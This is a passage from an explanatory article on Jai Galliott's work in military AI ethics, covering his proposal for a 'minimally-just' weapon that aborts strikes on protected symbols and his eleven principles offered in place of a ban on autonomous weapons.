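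He has also held several fellowships. He was an Australian Army Research Fellow before his fellowship at the Modern War Institute at West Point, which lists him for 2018–19. His author note in the 2020 survey article still includes the West Point fellowship, along with one at Oxford's Centre for Technology and Global Affairs. An undated note at the bookseller Porchlight Books describes the West Point position as non-residential and the Oxford one as a visiting fellowship, so neither was a regular academic job. The Royal Society of NSW, a learned society, calls him "an accomplished academic" working across philosophy, technology and military studies in a short profile.

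His present role is unconfirmed. The Australian Army's undated biography still calls him director of the VDST Group, but the newest book it lists is from 2021. The last dated publication that places him in the group is his 2021 paper with Cappuccio and Sandoval. The University of Queensland lists him under UNSW as a member of the study that ended in June 2024, but this doesn't establish that he was still at the university then. UNSW's page on value-sensitive design, also undated, names Cappuccio and the engineer Keith Joiner as its researchers, but not Galliott.

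UNSW Canberra is still working on the subject. In January 2025, UNSW announced a project to measure how well autonomous systems handle ethically difficult military situations, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency (UNSW, 2025). Deane-Peter Baker, a professor in the School of Humanities and Social Sciences, leads the project.

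## What do his later books and papers propose?

Most of Galliott's later books are collections he edited, so they show his interests more clearly than his own views. He makes his own proposals mainly in two papers. A 2018 paper describes a weapon that can abort an attack on a hospital or on people who are surrendering, and a 2022 paper proposes 11 design principles instead of a ban.

### The edited books

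*Super Soldiers* (2015), which he edited with his former doctoral supervisor Mianna Lotz, is about what armed forces may do to soldiers' bodies and minds to make them better fighters. *Commercial Space Exploration* (2016) covers how to govern private companies in space and includes a chapter by Galliott and the engineer Jason Scholz on responsibility for intelligent space robots. *Ethics and the Future of Spying* (2016), edited with the former intelligence officer Warren Reed, deals with what limits should apply to new ways of collecting secrets. *Big Data and Democracy* (2020), edited with the philosopher Kevin Macnish, is the furthest from the subject of weapons and covers how the mass analysis of personal data affects democratic politics.

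*Force Short of War in Modern Conflict* (2019) is closer to his early work. It deals with *jus ad vim*, the rules for using military force below the threshold of war, as in a single drone strike. Galliott had argued in 2012 that a very one-sided drone campaign might be justifiable only as policing, and a theory of limited force could help determine what such policing would allow.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021) is the most important of the collections for his views on robots. Galliott edited it with Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University, and Jens David Ohlin, a law professor at Cornell. In its description of the book, the publisher complains of a "heavily one-sided view of Killer Robots" and promises to restore some balance. The first of the book's four parts is called "The Case for Lethal Autonomous Weapons", and no part makes the case against them. But several contributors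 are more doubtful. Natalia Jevglevskaja and Rain Liivoja, who led the A$9 million study with Galliott, discuss humanitarian arguments for arms control. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, asks whether machines that enter a conflict without human oversight can meet the just war requirements for starting one.

In the opening chapter, MacIntosh makes the boldest claim, that rightful killing need not be under a human's direct control so long as it is "under the control of morality". If MacIntosh is right, meaningful human control matters much less than campaigners think. But somebody still has to find out whether a machine's conduct is moral, which is a large part of why people want a human in charge.

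Galliott wrote or co-wrote five of the 17 chapters. In one, he and Tim McFarland, who had reviewed *Military Robots*, dispute the argument from meaningful human control. In another, he and Austin Wyatt propose regional norms to prevent accidental or escalating clashes between increasingly autonomous weapons. The other three are the chapter on cadets' attitudes, an early statement of his principles for military AI, and a chapter with Scholz on the weapon they had proposed in 2018.

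### A missile that calls off its own attack

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), Galliott and Scholz proposed minimally-just AI, or MinAI, a narrow software check that engineers would add to a weapon. The software looks for things that the law protects, such as a Red Cross symbol, a hospital on a stored list or a sign of surrender. It stops the attack if it finds one that the people who chose the target did not expect, but it never chooses a target itself. Scholz was chief scientist of the defence research centre that funded the A$9 million study soon after this proposal.

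Galliott and Scholz contrast this with American roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which they consider the most advanced attempt at a "maximally-just" machine. The governor sits between a robot's decision to fire and its weapons. It turns sensor data into logical statements, for example that the target is close to a cultural landmark, and checks them against the prohibitions in the laws of war and the mission's orders. If nothing forbids the attack, the governor checks whether the orders require it. It then compares weapons and firing positions to find the least destructive way to hit the target, and must determine whether the remaining damage is too high for the target's military value.

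People find that last judgement hard too. MinAI needs only something like Arkin's first test, with a short list of prohibitions. Galliott and Scholz argue that the more a machine has to interpret, the more chances it has to make a fatal mistake. They think states have a moral duty to develop MinAI, whereas building the more ambitious kind of machine would at best be good but not required, and might even be wrong.

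Suppose officers aim a missile at a warehouse full of ammunition, and while it is in flight medics drive a truck marked with a red cross into the yard. The missile's camera detects the symbol, which is not in the target data, so the missile aborts the strike and logs the reason. If the officers had already known about the symbol and concluded that the enemy was misusing it, the missile would have carried on. This leaves the decision with people, but it also means the missile won't protect a marked hospital if officers know it is there and wrongly decide to attack it.

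The mistakes MinAI is meant to prevent do happen. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) cites attacks on medical sites whose coordinates the warring parties had already received. One example is the American bombing of a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people in 2015. A list of protected places stored in the weapon might prevent some of these attacks.

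MinAI seems well worth developing, but it is a poor reason to oppose a ban on autonomous weapons. Galliott and Scholz believed that campaigners wanted to ban all AI in weapons, which would have stopped work on MinAI too. But people choose a MinAI missile's target, so it isn't an autonomous weapon on the usual definition, and a treaty against autonomous weapons could still allow it.

### False symbols and altered images

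One way to defeat MinAI is to paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, which international law already prohibits, and that it may expose the culprits, because an army can check suspicious symbols with the Red Cross. Once officers know that a symbol is false, they can order the attack again, and the missile will no longer treat the symbol as unexpected. The trick therefore only delays the attack, but in a fast battle a delay may be all the enemy needs, and an army that keeps losing shots this way will be tempted to switch the software off.

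Hinck and colleagues suggest making the symbol harder to fake. A hospital would send out a radar signal, and the weapon would check the hospital's location against a database and exchange coded signals with it before breaking off the attack. This could work for a building, but a medic on foot can't carry the equipment.

Altered images are a subtler problem. Researchers had found that marks resembling ordinary wear on a stop sign could make a neural network classify it as a 45 mph speed sign every time. Similar marks might prevent a missile from detecting a real red cross, or make it detect one that no human could see. Galliott and Scholz cited a second team, who found that the marks failed against standard detectors, which must find a sign within a whole scene. The first team had cropped the signs by hand and given them to a classifier, which only labels what it receives. Galliott and Scholz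 accepted that the second team's finding did not settle the matter, and proposed publishing MinAI's code and training images so that others could find and fix weaknesses. Eight years later, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, still list such attacks among the weaknesses of image recognition.

A simpler defence of MinAI is that a missile that fails to detect a red cross does what an ordinary missile would have done, so the software can fail often and still save lives. This holds only if people remain as careful as before. An officer who expects the missile to catch mistakes may check the target less thoroughly, which would make each failure more harmful.

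Surrender is harder to recognise than a painted symbol. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the signs that someone is surrendering or injured depend heavily on context and can change quickly, which makes them extremely hard for a machine to read. Galliott and Scholz acknowledged that some of their constraints would be harder to build than others. A first version that recognised only symbols and listed places would still be useful.

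### Has anyone built it?

Engineers have built part of it. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard detector picking out the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. The closest thing to a product is Athena AI, from an Australian company of the same name. It looks for protected symbols, non-combatants, injuries and signs of surrender, and warns an operator not to attack when it finds them. According to *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), Athena's developers built the ideas of the 2018 paper into the project from the start. Scholz and Bornstein, who co-wrote that account, worked for the company. It describes how the team designed the system but does not report how often the system is right.

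Athena warns a person, whereas MinAI would stop the missile. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether such warnings change what people do. Trainee officers watched short filmed scenes and decided whether to shoot. Sometimes they saw on-screen labels that imitated Athena's, some of which were wrong. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision, and many trainees stopped trusting them after seeing one mistake. The scenes were simple and unhurried, so the labels might matter more in a confused fight. Still, if people tend to ignore warnings, that is a reason to prefer a missile that aborts by itself. Loss of trust is a problem for both designs, since soldiers who see a missile abort for no good reason may not want to use it again.

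There is no public evidence that any armed force has fielded a weapon with MinAI. In 2024 Hinck and colleagues were still proposing weapons that detect an emblem and call off the attack. They doubted that the software in current missiles and drones could tell an armoured ambulance from a combat vehicle of the same model.

Some of what Galliott and Scholz wrote about AI in 2018 is now out of date. They thought neural networks had "irresolvable problems" in open environments such as roads and war zones, and they suspected that the computers needed for general AI might never fit in a weapon. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that small drones can run recognition software on board, and that Ukraine's Avengers system identifies 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. General-purpose AI has reached armed forces much sooner than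 they suggested. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) extended its rules to frontier models, the most capable general systems.

Their worries about reliability have held up better. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, cites preliminary evidence that large language models make overconfident targeting recommendations in live operations. MinAI is more useful given such overconfidence, and it is also easier to build now that image recognition has improved.

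John Forge, a philosopher at Sydney University, rejects the whole enterprise because he thinks it is wrong to design weapons at all. In their 2021 debate, Galliott and Forge agreed that designers share responsibility for foreseeable harm. Galliott concluded that engineers who can make weapons safer should do so, and that if they withdraw, less scrupulous ones will take over. Forge replied that designs last longer than the purposes they were made for. German killing squads in the Soviet Union murdered at least a million people with a Mauser carbine designed in 1898. This is a serious objection to designing a new weapon but a weaker one to MinAI, which adds a restraint to existing missiles, because a later owner who removed the restraint would be left with an ordinary missile.

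### Eleven principles in place of a ban

In July 2022, *Taming the Killer Robot* (Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt 2022) made a much fuller case against a pre-emptive ban than Galliott's 2015 essay had. By then Galliott was a discipline leader in the Australian Department of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Group. Wyatt had moved to the same part of the department, and Cappuccio was deputy director of the VDST Group at UNSW.

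They find four flaws in a ban. The ethical flaw is that a ban would delay weapons that could make war less cruel, for instance by hitting targets more accurately. They think using autonomous weapons may sometimes be obligatory, and cite MacIntosh's example of a villager who activates a robot to stop murderous invaders. The scientific flaw is that a ban would keep researchers from collecting the data they need to judge whether such weapons and similar civilian machines deserve trust. Both points count more against a ban on research than against a ban on use, which would still let researchers test how well a machine recognises civilians.

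The political flaw is the most serious. An autonomous weapon may differ from a remotely piloted drone only in its software, which may be close to a civilian drone's. States also disagree about what counts as autonomous. Inspectors could not check a weapon without deep access to its code, so a ban might push governments into secret programmes. These difficulties are a reason, missing from the 2015 essay, why the success of earlier bans may not carry over. But they also affect regulation, because inspectors who can't see the code can't tell whether a weapon follows ethical principles.

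The motivational flaw is that a ban would restrain careful developers in democracies and leave the weapons to militias with fewer scruples. Like the claim in his 2015 essay, this is an equally strong objection to regulation. The whole argument also assumes that a ban must cover everything, but a treaty could prohibit only weapons that attack people, the ICRC's particular concern.

Instead of a ban, Galliott and colleagues propose three conditions for using an autonomous weapon ethically. Its designers must have sound moral aims, such as reducing harm to civilians. The technology must be good enough to achieve those aims. The decision to deploy it must respect just war theory, the rules of engagement and any further norms that apply to autonomy. They complain that campaigners treat immature technology as proof that armed forces will ignore the other two conditions. They elaborate on the conditions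 in 11 principles, which draw on civilian codes and the Pentagon's five principles for AI.

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Social and political legitimacy | The weapon reflects society's values, and independent experts regularly review the principles |
| National compliance | Forces follow their own country's laws and standards |
| Interoperability | Allied systems can recognise and communicate with each other |
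| Justification and explainability | Forces use the weapon only in a just conflict, and people can examine its decisions |
| Human control and accountability | Everyone involved answers for their own part |
| Certified safety and security | An outside body, preferably international, sets the standards |
| Ethics by design | Engineers look for moral problems before they build |
| No unjust bias | Developers check training data for errors that could endanger particular groups |
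| Flourishing personnel | The system does not erode soldiers' skills, dignity or mental health |
| Care for the environment | The weapon limits damage to nature and spares cultural sites |
| Readiness for malfunction | The weapon stays controllable and limits the damage when it fails |

The principle on accountability drops Galliott's 2015 suggestion that a machine might be responsible. The 2022 paper says that people cannot meaningfully blame "nonhuman entities" and treats a system's unpredictability as a risk that its makers and commanders choose to take. However, its standard for human control is about as loose as the one in his 2016 article, since it requires only an "indirect, asynchronous influence" over the weapon's decisions.

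Galliott and colleagues say that a MinAI weapon would satisfy the principles, but that this would not make every use of it right. They admit that the principles are general, may conflict and may be hard to enforce. They rely on independent experts for enforcement, who would do much of their work in secret and publish heavily redacted reports. As evidence that such experts can have an effect, they cite the bad publicity Google suffered when its AI ethics board collapsed after barely a week. But that pressure came from staff and the public, who knew what was going on and would know much less about a classified weapon.

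The case for principles over a ban therefore depends heavily on trusting armed forces to check themselves. Galliott and two colleagues write that democratic forces test new technology thoroughly and to standards at least as strict as civilian ones. They may be right, but two of the three worked for a defence department, which is a reason to want other evidence.

*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* expresses less confidence, even though it argues that supporters of a ban have not yet proved their case. It predicts that many autonomous weapons will fail proper tests and that manufacturers and armed forces may then press for lower requirements. This danger is more plausible than the one Galliott and colleagues dismiss, that generals will be mesmerised by "Terminator"-like robots. A force can test a weapon honestly, find that it falls short and still field it because an enemy has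 something similar.

Australia's record gives some support to both sides. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recount the Brereton Report of 2020, which found credible evidence that 25 Australian personnel were involved in unlawfully killing 39 civilians or prisoners in Afghanistan. Those were crimes by soldiers, not failures of weapons testing, and Defence itself commissioned the inquiry. But the force's existing laws and ethics training did not prevent the killings. Defence's 2026 AI policy covers systems from research through to decommissioning, as Galliott and colleagues wanted. Yet a 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, says that published doctrine still sets no standard for a commander who orders a strike on an AI's recommendation.

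The principles go beyond self-policing, since the one on safety includes a preference for standards set by a body such as the United Nations. If states agreed to such standards and let outsiders check the results, much of the objection would no longer apply. States would also have to agree on definitions and open their code to inspection, which are the obstacles that Galliott and colleagues think make a ban unworkable.
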